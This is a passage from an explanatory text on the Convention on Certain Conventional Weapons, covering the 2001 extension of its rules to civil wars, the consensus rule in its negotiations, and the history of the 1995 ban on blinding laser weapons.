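Duties do become unequal in coalition wars, as with A and B in the example, and when a reservation changes a rule for one state. Some governments have reduced the problem by promising more than Article 7 requires. According to the United Nations record, Australia, South Africa and Switzerland declared that they understand Protocol IV to apply in all circumstances, which seems to include wars against states that have not accepted it. Armed forces also have a practical reason to keep one set of rules, since a soldier trained to record every minefield is unlikely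 to learn a second procedure for enemies that have not accepted Protocol II.

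## How were the rules extended to civil wars?

The 1980 text covered wars between states, foreign occupations, and wars of national liberation, but no other civil wars. When a government that had accepted the protocols on mines and incendiary weapons fought rebels on its own territory, neither side was bound by them.

Governments had long preferred lighter rules for civil wars than for wars between countries. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share only one article on civil wars, known as common Article 3. It requires both sides to treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, including prisoners and the wounded, but it does not mention weapons. In the 1970s Norway proposed the same rules for both kinds of war, because the victims suffer in the same way. The Diplomatic Conference instead wrote a shorter treaty for civil wars, Additional Protocol II, which applies only if the rebels control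 territory.

One reason for this caution was the legal position of rebels, as two US officials explain in Kaye and Solomon (2002), *The Second Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. A soldier in a war between states has a right to fight. The enemy may not prosecute him for lawful acts of war and must treat him as a prisoner of war if it captures him. Rebels have no such right. Governments want to keep the power to try them for murder or treason, and feared that rules binding both sides would make rebels look like lawful combatants.

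By the 1990s, most of the wars in which people were dying fell outside the rules. The American lawyer Matheson writes in *Filling the Gaps in the Conventional Weapons Convention* that fighters in Angola and Mozambique routinely used anti-personnel mines, which killed large numbers of civilians. A government could also try to avoid the rules by calling its war internal. The Soviet Union had treated its war in Afghanistan that way, although Matheson considers it international.

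### Mines and lasers

The parties first dealt with the gap at the First Review Conference, held in several sessions in 1995 and 1996 to rewrite the mines protocol. China, India and Pakistan opposed extending the protocol to civil wars, arguing that this would intrude on their sovereignty and put their forces at a disadvantage against insurgents who ignored the rules. But a stricter protocol would have meant little if it did not cover the wars where mines harmed civilians most, and the three states eventually conceded the point. In return, they obtained language stating that the protocol could not be used to justify foreign intervention or be treated as recognition of insurgents.

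Article 1(2) of the amended protocol, adopted in May 1996, extends the rules on mines beyond the situations covered by the Convention to those covered by common Article 3. Common Article 3 has a lower threshold than Additional Protocol II, so the rules apply once there is an armed conflict, even if the rebels hold no territory.

Extending the rules to civil wars made it harder to agree on inspections. The United States had proposed them to investigate alleged violations, but non-aligned governments refused to consider them. Matheson writes that these governments objected more strongly because inspectors could now have examined their operations against rebels.

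The laser protocol has no scope clause, and it was ready seven months before the mines protocol. Austria had proposed that it apply "in all circumstances", including peacetime, and seven states supported that wording. Three preferred to name both kinds of armed conflict, international and civil. China suggested using whatever scope the parties agreed for mines, and the delegations accepted this and recorded it in their committee's report. Then the mines talks in Vienna broke down over other matters, so there was no final clause to copy. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that the delegations adopted the laser protocol anyway.

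Doswald-Beck, then a lawyer at the ICRC, concluded that the negotiators had meant the protocol to cover civil wars. In *CCW Review Conference Adopts New Measure* (December 2001), however, Wade Boese of the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, counted the amended mines protocol as the only one that applied to civil wars. Both readings are defensible. The Convention's original Article 1 set the scope for all its protocols, which favours Boese's reading, but the delegations had recorded an agreement to go further.

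### The amendment of 2001

After 1996, a government fighting rebels could be bound by the rules on mines but still free to ignore the limits on incendiary weapons. Matheson called this "bizarre and unjustifiable". The United States and others proposed amending Article 1 so that the whole Convention would apply to civil wars. The ICRC at first preferred a separate protocol on scope because it feared that opening the main text would put other provisions at risk, but it later supported the amendment.

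The proposal to extend the rules to civil wars had the broadest support of the five under discussion before the Second Review Conference, according to Boese's *CCW Countries Get Ready for Review Conference*. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told the conference that internal conflicts were claiming many more casualties than wars between states, in a message quoted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The conference met in Geneva from 11 to 21 December 2001, with 65 of the 88 parties present. It agreed to the amendment by consensus and postponed final decisions on the other four proposals.

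The amendment was probably easier to adopt because it restricted no new weapon and the parties had settled the language on sovereignty five years earlier. They could also adopt it without being bound by it, since each government would decide later whether to accept it.

### The new Article 1, paragraph by paragraph

The amended article has seven paragraphs, which the United Nations' *Report of Main Committee I* (2001) sets out in full.

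Paragraph 1 keeps the scope of 1980, including wars of national liberation.

Paragraph 2 adds the situations covered by common Article 3. It excludes riots, isolated acts of violence and similar disturbances, because these are not armed conflicts. The article sets no level of violence at which a disturbance becomes an armed conflict, so a government can still deny that it is fighting one.

Paragraph 3 requires "each party to the conflict" to apply the rules, which includes armed groups that never agreed to them. Lawyers usually explain this by saying that a state accepts a treaty on behalf of everyone on its territory. According to the Dutch Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention*, Mexico declared that it understands the conflicts in this paragraph as those covered by common Article 3. That reading prevents a government from applying the higher threshold of Additional Protocol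 II.

Paragraph 4 protects a state's sovereignty and its government's responsibility to restore order and defend its territory "by all legitimate means". Near the end of the talks, Russia insisted that the amendment must not prevent states from taking legitimate measures against terrorism. Kaye and Solomon report that many delegations suspected Russia wanted an exception for some civil wars. Mexico, Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands, the United States and the ICRC replied that "legitimate" means in accordance with humanitarian law and other international rules. The Holy See repeated this in a formal declaration when it accepted the amendment. Russia attached no declaration to its acceptance in 2007. The narrow reading of "legitimate" is more convincing, because a government that could set the rules aside whenever it was restoring order would hardly ever have to apply them in a civil war.

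Paragraph 5 forbids anyone to use the Convention to justify intervening in the conflict or in the state's other affairs. Under paragraph 6, applying the rules does not change the legal status of an armed group or of disputed territory. These two paragraphs address the fears of 1996, but paragraph 6 also gives rebels less reason to comply, because a rebel commander who marks every minefield can still be tried for taking up arms.

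Paragraph 7 lets any protocol adopted after 1 January 2002 apply, exclude or modify this wider scope. Protocol V applies it by referring to the amended Article 1, so its parties must follow the protocol after a civil war even if they have not accepted the amendment. A future protocol could exclude civil wars. Mexico reserved the right to take whatever position suited it when the parties negotiate future protocols.

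### Who has accepted it

Canada was the first state to accept the amendment, in July 2002. Norway became the twentieth on 18 November 2003, which brought the amendment into force in May 2004. China, France and the United Kingdom were among the first twenty. India followed in 2005, Russia in 2007 and the United States, which had pushed for the change, in 2009.

Acceptance of the amendment then slowed. According to the United Nations record, 73 states had accepted it by the end of 2009, and only 17 more did so in the next fifteen years, most recently Trinidad and Tobago. The original Article 1 still applies to the 38 parties that have not accepted the amendment.

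The 38 include Israel, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Mali and Uganda. Some of them still have duties in civil wars because they have accepted protocols that themselves cover such wars. The table, based on UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories*, shows five cases.

| State | Protocols that apply in civil wars by their own terms | Laser protocol (scope open to dispute) | Protocols that keep the 1980 scope |
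|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Amended II | Accepted | I, II (1980) |
| Pakistan | Amended II, V | Accepted | I, II (1980), III |
| Mali | Amended II, V | Accepted | I, II (1980), III |
| Saudi Arabia | V | Accepted | I, III |
| Uganda | None | Not accepted | I, II (1980), III |

Of the 38 parties, 23 have accepted the amended mines protocol, and eight of the remaining 15 have accepted Protocol V. Of the seven that have accepted neither, four have accepted the laser protocol, whose scope is open to dispute. The other three, Djibouti, Togo and Uganda, have accepted only the original three protocols, none of which applies to them in a civil war. But these three states belong to the Mine Ban Convention, so they may not use anti-personnel mines in any circumstances.

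The figure of 38 may be somewhat too high. Boese reported that states joining the Convention later would be presumed to accept the wider scope unless they said otherwise. Cameroon joined in 2006, after the amendment had entered into force, and has sent no separate acceptance, so the official lists count it as outside the amendment. By Boese's account, the amendment binds Cameroon anyway. The presumption does not cover Djibouti, Togo or Uganda, which joined in the 1990s, before the amendment.

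A larger gap is in the Convention's membership. Syria, Yemen, Myanmar, Ethiopia, Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan, Libya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have all had civil wars this century, and none of them is a party. The amendment would not change the rules in any of these wars even if all 128 parties accepted it.

### Does customary law fill the gap?

Some lawyers consider the missing acceptances unimportant. Customary law binds states because they generally follow its rules and regard them as law. If it already forbids the same weapons in civil wars, a government gains little by staying outside the amendment.

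The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave this argument its best-known support on 2 October 1995, while the First Review Conference was meeting in Vienna. The tribunal had to decide whether it could try Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, even if the fighting in Bosnia was internal. In the *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), the judges reasoned that it would be absurd to let a state use against its own rebels weapons that it may not use against another state. Their main example was chemical weapons. One of the judges, Georges Abi-Saab, later briefed delegates during preparations for the 2001 conference.

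The judges also held that only some of the rules for international wars had come to apply to civil wars, and that these applied only in their general essence, without the detailed regulation. This weakens the decision as a substitute for the amendment, because the CCW's protocols consist largely of detailed regulation.

The ICRC's study *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), edited by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, went further. It reviewed military manuals, national laws and official statements from many countries and concluded that most customary rules apply in both international and civil wars. Its list includes bans on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers. Customary law seems to replace the treaty almost completely for these two weapons, because each ban fits into a sentence or two.

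The study's rules are a poorer substitute for the protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. Its rule on landmines requires "particular care" to limit their indiscriminate effects. Under the amended mines protocol, no more than one in 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may still work after 120 days. Protocol III forbids dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, whereas the study's rule again requires particular care to spare civilians. Under that rule, a government could drop incendiary weapons on such a target in its own territory and claim that it had taken enough care.

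States can also dispute that a customary rule exists, which they cannot do with a treaty rule they have accepted. The United States objected in 2006 that the study gave too much weight to documents such as military manuals and too little to what armed forces do in battle.

In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court agreed to make the use of undetectable fragments a war crime in both international and civil wars. That supports the view that the ban already applied in civil wars. But this amendment also binds only the states that accept it, and it entered into force in April 2020 for Luxembourg alone, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute*.

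## Why does every decision need consensus, and what does that do?

The parties adopted the 2001 amendment by consensus, as they have every protocol. The chair announces a decision without a vote, and it stands if no party present formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but a single objection blocks the text even if every other party supports it.

The consensus requirement comes partly from an ambiguous phrase in Article 8 of the Convention, but more from habit. The word "consensus" does not appear in the text.

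### What Article 8 requires

Any party may propose an amendment or a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General sends the proposal to all parties and must convene a conference if a majority of them, and at least eighteen, agree to hold one. With 128 parties, a majority is 65, so a minority cannot stop a conference from meeting.

Article 8 also sets out who may adopt a text. The ICRC edition says that amendments to the Convention "may be adopted only by the High Contracting Parties", and that amendments to a protocol may be adopted only by the states that have accepted it. Israel has not accepted Protocol III, so it has no say over amendments to it. For a new protocol, the Secretary-General must invite every state, including those outside the Convention, and all of them may take full part.

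The article is much less clear about how a conference decides. New protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and similar wording covers amendments. The 1980 conference adopted the Convention without a vote, and the parties have since treated the phrase as requiring them to do the same.

The conferences' rules of procedure add little. Under Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the conference takes its decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". This extends Article 8 to agendas and reports, which the article does not mention. Some other rules would make more sense in a body that votes. For instance, a delegate may move to adjourn a debate, and the conference must decide at once after two speeches in favour and two against.

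The yearly conferences on amended Protocol II have a more explicit rule, which is to decide according to "established practice under the Convention", as set out in the United Nations' *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013). That practice grew out of 1970s disarmament diplomacy. UNODA (2026) describes how a special session of the General Assembly affirmed the central role of consensus in 1978, the year preparations for the CCW began. The Assembly explicitly instructed the Committee on Disarmament to work by consensus, but the CCW contains no such instruction.

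### Could the parties vote?

*Majorities, Not Consensus*, from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, makes the main legal argument that the convention's members could decide by vote. It says delegates did not vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. It cites an opinion that the UN Office of Legal Affairs gave in 1995, the year of the First Review Conference. The lawyers concluded that the earlier procedure set no rule for the future, because it resulted from a failure to decide, and that the conference was free to choose another.

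The argument against voting is that "in the same manner" refers to what the 1980 conference did, whatever its reasons. General treaty law also gives weight to how parties have applied a treaty since making it, and the parties to this convention have never voted on a protocol. The case for voting is therefore weaker for new protocols than for agendas and working groups, where the only obstacles are Rule 34 and habit.

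Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, writes that the CCW has no majority vote for settling disputes, even over procedure. That is accurate in practice, because the parties would first have to agree to hold a vote, and they would normally make that decision by consensus too.

A conference president could try to bypass consensus by calling a vote and overruling any objection. Under the 2006 rules, a president's ruling stands "unless overruled by the Conference". A president with majority support would win if overruling takes a majority, and a single supporter would be enough if it takes consensus. But the outvoted governments could dispute the result or leave the Convention, and no president seems to have risked it.

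### Two chances to refuse

A state can already avoid rules it does not want by declining to accept a protocol. The consensus requirement also lets it stop other states from adopting the protocol at all. At a conference that votes, a state that loses can still refuse to join the treaty, but it cannot stop the others from adopting it.

The main advantage of optional protocols is that willing states can go ahead while others wait, but under the consensus rule they can do so only if the unwilling states let them. Several governments have allowed protocols that they were not joining themselves. The United States let the laser protocol pass long before accepting it, and Mexico did not block the two later texts that it has never accepted.

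A state may still have reasons to block a protocol that it could decline to join. Allies that join might refuse to take part in operations that use the weapon, or to store it on their territory. Courts might later treat the rule as customary law. Objecting also gives a state bargaining power, as China, India and Pakistan found in the talks on mines and civil wars.

### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus usually argue that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, since a government that cannot be outvoted has less to fear from taking part. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that fourteen states, including the United States, China, India and Israel, called the CCW "the" or "the most" appropriate forum for talks on autonomous weapons at the parties' annual meeting in 2024. By contrast, the United States,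 Russia and China have not joined the separate treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

Brazil replied at the same meeting that having all the major stakeholders present was an advantage, but should not become an excuse for indefinite delay. The United States, Russia, China and India have all accepted rules on all five subjects covered by the protocols, so keeping them in the negotiations has led to real obligations. But each of them could have blocked the texts they accepted, and the drawback of consensus is that other texts could not be adopted.

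A second defence of consensus is that it protects states that object to a ban. If most governments could adopt a ban over a state's objection, that state might face political pressure to obey it, and perhaps a claim that the ban had become customary law. But a treaty does not bind a state that stays out of it, and a state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by that rule too. Blocking a protocol in the CCW also does not prevent the same pressure from a treaty made elsewhere, where the objecting state may have no influence over the wording.

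Defenders of consensus also expect better compliance, because governments are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. Jean Pictet of the ICRC had made a similar argument at Lugano. This is a good reason to require each state's consent before a rule binds it, which Article 4 already does. Consensus also requires the consent of states that will not be bound. Their military experts may make a text more practical, which could help the states that do join.

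States that agree to a protocol may not comply with it later. Russia has accepted every protocol, yet in 2024 a group of 46 states expressed deep concern about reports that it was breaking its CCW obligations in Ukraine. Russia replied that it respects amended Protocol II. One disputed case cannot show whether compliance would be better or worse under majority voting.

Human Rights Watch (2022) wanted states to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW and decide by majority. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, is a precedent for getting past a deadlock. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea stopped a UN conference from adopting it by consensus. A few days later the General Assembly adopted the same treaty by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions (DIPublico, *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*). Supporters of a blocked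 CCW protocol could also take their text to the Assembly, but it would become a separate treaty.

### How likely is it that 128 states all agree?

Consensus among 128 parties can be unlikely even when each one is very likely to agree. If each party accepts a proposed text with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99^128, or about 28%. If the probability for each party is 0.999, the chance rises to about 88%.

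A two-thirds majority is far easier to reach than consensus. Even if each party had only a 75% chance of accepting, at least 86 of the 128 would accept about 98% of the time, while the chance of unanimity would be practically zero.

Real governments do not decide independently. The 27 members of the European Union are all parties, and they coordinate their positions. If they acted as a single state with a 0.99 probability of agreeing, the chance of consensus would rise from 28% to about 36%. Diplomats also rewrite a text until the known objections are gone, and a government that dislikes the result may not want to be the only one to object. Some parties do not attend. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists 89 participating parties, and if that many decided independently, the chance would be about 41%.

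The probability of accepting a proposal also differs greatly between states. Most parties will accept almost any limit on a weapon they do not have, while a few with large arsenals may be almost certain to refuse. If 127 parties are sure to accept and one has a 10% chance of accepting, the chance of agreement is 10%.

The calculation shows that the outcome depends on the most reluctant party, though it is not a forecast. Once the other parties have decided to accept, more enthusiasm from them makes no difference. Adding a member can lower the chance of agreement but never raise it, which is awkward for a treaty meant for every state to join. A new protocol also usually needs several decisions before its final adoption. If each party has a 0.999 probability of accepting each decision, five independent decisions would all pass only about 53% of the time.

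### What one objector can do

A state that wants to prevent a new rule can usually object before there is a final text, when the parties set an agenda, start a working group or approve that group's report. Consensus also favours delay, because when a meeting ends without a decision, only the states that want a new rule lose anything.

Because decisions need consensus, one state can keep a topic off the agenda. In 2021 Russia blocked an agenda item on Protocol III, according to Varella, and the parties have since had no dedicated place to discuss how states apply the limits on incendiary weapons. Nine states asked for the item again in 2024, but Russia saw no justification for separate discussions and wanted the parties to concentrate on carrying out the existing rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed "a few countries" for the lack of progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at the 2021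 review conference. It is hard to know how many states oppose a proposal, because others can stay silent when one state objects.

The rules of procedure have also become a target. The parties confirm them again at later meetings, and the preparatory agenda for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in 2026 still included confirming the rules adopted in 2016. Confirmation is normally a formality, but a state can withhold it until it gets something in return.

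Russia did this in 2024 over the rights of observers. Under the 2006 rules, the ICRC and organisations such as the European Union may take part in the deliberations, while non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings and speak if the meeting approves. Russia argued that the chapter on observers was vague and that some observers had politicised the talks. It would confirm the rules only if non-governmental participants spoke once each, informally, after the parties had finished their discussion, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner".

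Austria replied that delegates could already raise a point of order against an improper statement. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to make a change so close to an amendment of the rules. After hours of private consultations, most of the first day was gone and the parties still could not agree, so they held the three-day meeting informally. They had also met informally in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. Løvold traces the dispute mainly to the European Union's use of its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The dispute resumed in November 2026, when Russian objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

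Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into a requirement, and that any state able to withhold agreement gains disproportionate leverage. Non-aligned governments used the same leverage in the 1990s to keep inspections out of the mines protocol. Acheson (2022) therefore puts too much of the blame on one government in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, which calls the Convention a "one-state forum" because of Russia's conduct.

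Objectors can also let work continue but weaken its purpose. The parties usually prepare new rules in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a working group open to all of them, whose mandate sets its task and deadline. A group with a mandate to "negotiate a protocol" must work toward a binding text, while one with a mandate to "consider" proposals can complete its task without producing any rules.

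In November 2026, the parties gave the experts on autonomous weapons two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). An instrument can be either a binding treaty or a political declaration, so governments that want a treaty and governments that oppose one could both accept the word. The compromise keeps the talks going, but any state that opposes binding rules can object again when the experts report.

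## Why did states agree to ban blinding lasers before they were used in war?

The parties adopted Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, by consensus in October 1995, although the United States had opposed any such protocol that January. By the time the parties met, the United States had ordered a rifle-mounted laser for its army and a Chinese company was advertising another, but no government had openly used one in battle.

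### From a failed resolution to a draft protocol

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 it tried again with Switzerland at an International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments also attend. Their draft resolution treated the use of lasers against people as illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected. Doswald-Beck writes that most of the other states knew nothing about the weapons and thought they were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

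Sweden also raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and at two disarmament meetings in 1988, without success. An American legal memorandum, reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, cited these failures as a sign that a ban had no international support.

The ICRC then held four expert meetings. At the first, in June 1989, weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether armies were likely to get such lasers and what the lasers would do. The second, in 1990, covered the technology and the injuries in detail. At the third, that November, participants compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it is better to be blinded than killed. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries joined some of the scientists to consider the law. They disagreed on whether blinding soldiers with lasers was already illegal, but most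 wanted a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol. The ICRC published the findings in 1993 as *Blinding Weapons* and sent the book to every state.

The coming CCW review conference was meant to deal with mines. Most governments did not want to spend time on a weapon that had hardly hurt anyone, and only persistent Swedish pressure kept new protocols on the agenda. When Sweden and the ICRC presented drafts in August 1994, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke supported a ban, and by January 1995, 25 countries did. Only the United States opposed a protocol altogether, but it could still have blocked one.

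### How close the weapons were

The most advanced American system was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would have mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy optics. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the US Army also stated that the LCMS could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August 1995 the military ordered fifty of them, plus 25 low-power training units, for $16.8 million, as the first step in a plan to buy about 2,500. By one estimate, the United States had already spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding any. It had sent two vehicle-mounted Stingray lasers to the Gulf War in 1991 but had not used them.

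The Chinese company Norinco exhibited its ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines in spring 1995. The device weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod. Norinco advertised that the laser could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and the eye of someone looking through a magnifying sight at almost five.

In the early 1980s, Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on some of its warships. It later withdrew the device, which Doswald-Beck describes as the only blinding laser any state had deployed.

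### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

In 1988, the US Army's lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. In February 1995, President Clinton told three members of Congress who wanted a ban that talks on lasers might distract from the more urgent problem of mines. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, finds this argument unconvincing because those three members were leading campaigners against mines.

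That May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, most of them unknown to the public and to most of Congress. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and the ICRC's contacts with prompting a high-level Pentagon study. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, supporting a ban. Perry found few senior officers who thought blinding was useful or appropriate. His deputy undersecretary for policy, Jan Lodal, told the *Washington Post* that many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements".

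On 1 September the Pentagon prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind the unaided eye permanently, and supported negotiations. Human Rights Watch suspected that officials had worded the policy to protect every existing programme, including the LCMS, which they had ordered the day before. But on 5 October the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS. The cancellation is the best evidence that the change was sincere, because the Army could have kept the LCMS under the new wording by calling it a weapon against optics.

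### Three weeks in Vienna

The review conference opened on 25 September 1995 and gave the laser protocol four half-day sessions. China, which had not taken a position before, said on the second day that it was ready to negotiate. Ten states wanted to ban production as well as use. The proposal failed after four other states objected that a production ban would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate rules for them. Austria did secure a ban on transfers, after warning that a party might otherwise supply the weapon to a state outside the protocol.

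On 3 October the few states most concerned settled the disputed wording among themselves and presented it as the only possible version. Fifteen governments said they would have preferred a stricter text, but no government blocked this one. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. The breakdown of the mines talks may have helped, because delegates had little else to show for three weeks of work.

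When the protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield, in a statement carried by the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). That claim overlooks the British ships and the 1899 declaration against gas shells, which also banned a weapon in advance but did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War.

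### What made agreement possible

Horror at blindness was the campaign's most public argument. The ICRC put soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover of its brochure, and associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined its appeal. Lodal's remark suggests that Pentagon officials felt some of the same revulsion. Without that revulsion, it is hard to explain why the protocol singles out blindness when armies may still use lasers to kill. But it doesn't explain why states agreed when they did, since blindness was just as horrible in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland made no progress towards a ban.

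The medical evidence helped governments answer the claim that blinding is kinder than killing. Peters writes that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Soldiers blinded by lasers would not return, because doctors could not repair the retina. Support for a ban grew after the ICRC circulated these findings in a brochure, although lobbying was under way at the same time. The findings did not convince the Army's lawyers, one of whom wrote in November 1995 that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. Perry rejected this reading the following May.

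An essay on the legal website Just Security argues that advances in treating blindness may make the medical case for the ban obsolete, and that the law should state principles instead of banning particular technologies. But a treatment available in a few advanced hospitals would not help most soldiers. A general principle had also failed to settle the matter before 1995, because government lawyers who applied the rule against unnecessary suffering to blinding lasers reached opposite conclusions.

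There is good evidence that the lasers' military value was doubtful. They need a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and the operator cannot easily tell whether it has hit anything. In July 1995 the US Army admitted that it still had not worked out tactics for them. Much of this evidence comes from Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for the ban, but Lodal confirmed the main point. Still, some officers wanted the weapons. One general at the Army's infantry school thought many of the lasers would be ideal for peacekeeping, and the Marine Corps ranked a laser of its own fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat.

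The Marines wanted that laser partly because they feared enemy lasers, which their planners warned could permanently blind Marines using binoculars or rangefinders. Fear for one's own troops can therefore lead to an arms race as easily as to a ban. It became an argument for a ban once governments expected the weapon to spread. The ICRC's experts had estimated in 1991 that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, and Norinco's sales leaflet made even that estimate look too long. When the Pentagon explained why it had cancelled the LCMS, it cited a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from proliferating. The ICRC also predicted that mass-produced blinding lasers would cost no more than a rifle, though each LCMS cost at least $85,000.

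The negotiating record most clearly supports the last cause, that the ban left room for other lasers. Armies already relied on them to measure distances and guide bombs. The ICRC's draft would have banned blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, and several governments refused to go that far. Britain said that an early draft would force it to restrict its rangefinders, which would reduce accuracy. Both Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could be charged with war crimes. The conference rewrote the draft to meet these objections, and both countries accepted the result.

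By January 1995, horror at the weapons and medical evidence had persuaded most governments to support a ban, but not the United States. Over the next nine months, the Chinese weapon went on sale, Congress learned about the American ones, the Pentagon found it hardly needed them, and the protocol's text became narrower. These changes came too close together to tell which mattered most.

### Has anyone broken the ban?

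*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) found no known case of a party violating the protocol, or of any state using a permanently blinding laser in an armed conflict. The best-known allegations are older than the ban. American military intelligence considered it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. In the Gulf War, an American soldier looking at an Iraqi bunker through a rangefinder saw a red flash and lost the sight in one eye. The ICRC described him as one of the first victims of a blinding laser weapon, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995). But an Iraqi soldier measuring the distance to him with an ordinary laser could have caused the same injury.

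Later disputes have mostly been about dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people only temporarily. Human Rights Watch (1998) warned the US defence secretary that their spread could make the ban meaningless, because a soldier could easily use a dazzler to blind someone on purpose. A beam that dazzles at a distance can burn the retina at close range. American forces later used dazzlers in Iraq.

Several governments have accused China of misusing lasers. In 2018 the United States reported minor eye injuries to two airmen near the Chinese base in Djibouti. The Philippine coast guard said in 2023 that a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors, and in July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at one of its aircraft over the Red Sea. China disputed all three accounts. As far as is known, none of the incidents took place in an armed conflict or caused permanent blindness,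 so the accusations, even if true, do not establish a breach of Protocol IV.

Some of the newest laser weapons, such as the Iron Beam system that the Israeli military received in December 2025, destroy rockets and drones by heating them. The protocol allows these weapons but requires parties that use them to take feasible precautions against blinding people.

The absence of known use is good evidence that no army has blinded enemies on a large scale, since military hospitals would have noticed the injuries. It is weaker evidence against isolated cases, because the beam is silent and often invisible, a rangefinder can leave similar burns, and no inspectors look for violations. The absence of known use is also little evidence of whether states have stockpiled the weapons. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, claims that no state has ever produced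 them, but no one verifies this.

The absence of use also does not show that the treaty caused the restraint. The United States cancelled the LCMS before the conference had adopted the protocol, and did not join the protocol until 2009. Armies might have lost interest anyway, especially once dazzlers could do a similar job. Still, the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS five weeks after ordering it, and Doswald-Beck saw signs in 1996 that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market. Without the campaign and the talks, at least some of these weapons would probably have reached soldiers.

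### Is it a precedent for autonomous weapons?

*Precedent for Preemption* urges the CCW's parties to ban autonomous weapons in the same way. It argues that autonomous weapons, like blinding lasers, offend the public conscience, could spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and raise legal doubts that a specific rule would settle. It also points out that the laser ban did not harm useful technology. Armies still guide bombs with lasers, and surgeons use them to correct eyesight.

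Crootof replied that the two weapons have little in common. She drew on her own study of past bans and another by the legal scholar Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one of the twelve, pressure from civil society, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers had known effects and adequate substitutes, so states knew what they were giving up. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and operate where people would die. Some armed forces already use them, and governments do not agree on how to define them.

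Human Rights Watch accepts that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, but concludes that this difference makes a ban more urgent. Crootof answers that urgency does not make states willing to give up a weapon. Her argument is stronger. The United States reversed its position on lasers within nine months, which shows that a leading developer can change its mind, but its own officers hardly wanted the weapon.

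Her list is not a strict test, however, because the laser ban does not meet two of the twelve conditions. Blinding lasers are not indiscriminate, and violations are hard to detect. The ban also supports the campaigners' more modest claim that governments can act before there are many victims.

So far the talks on autonomous weapons have gone as Crootof expected. The parties adopted the laser protocol 14 months after they received the first drafts. They took more than ten years to agree even to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, as the president of the 2026 review conference acknowledged in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Crootof still wanted these weapons regulated, preferably through a separate framework convention with protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation.

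## How do definitions based on a weapon's purpose let weapons through?

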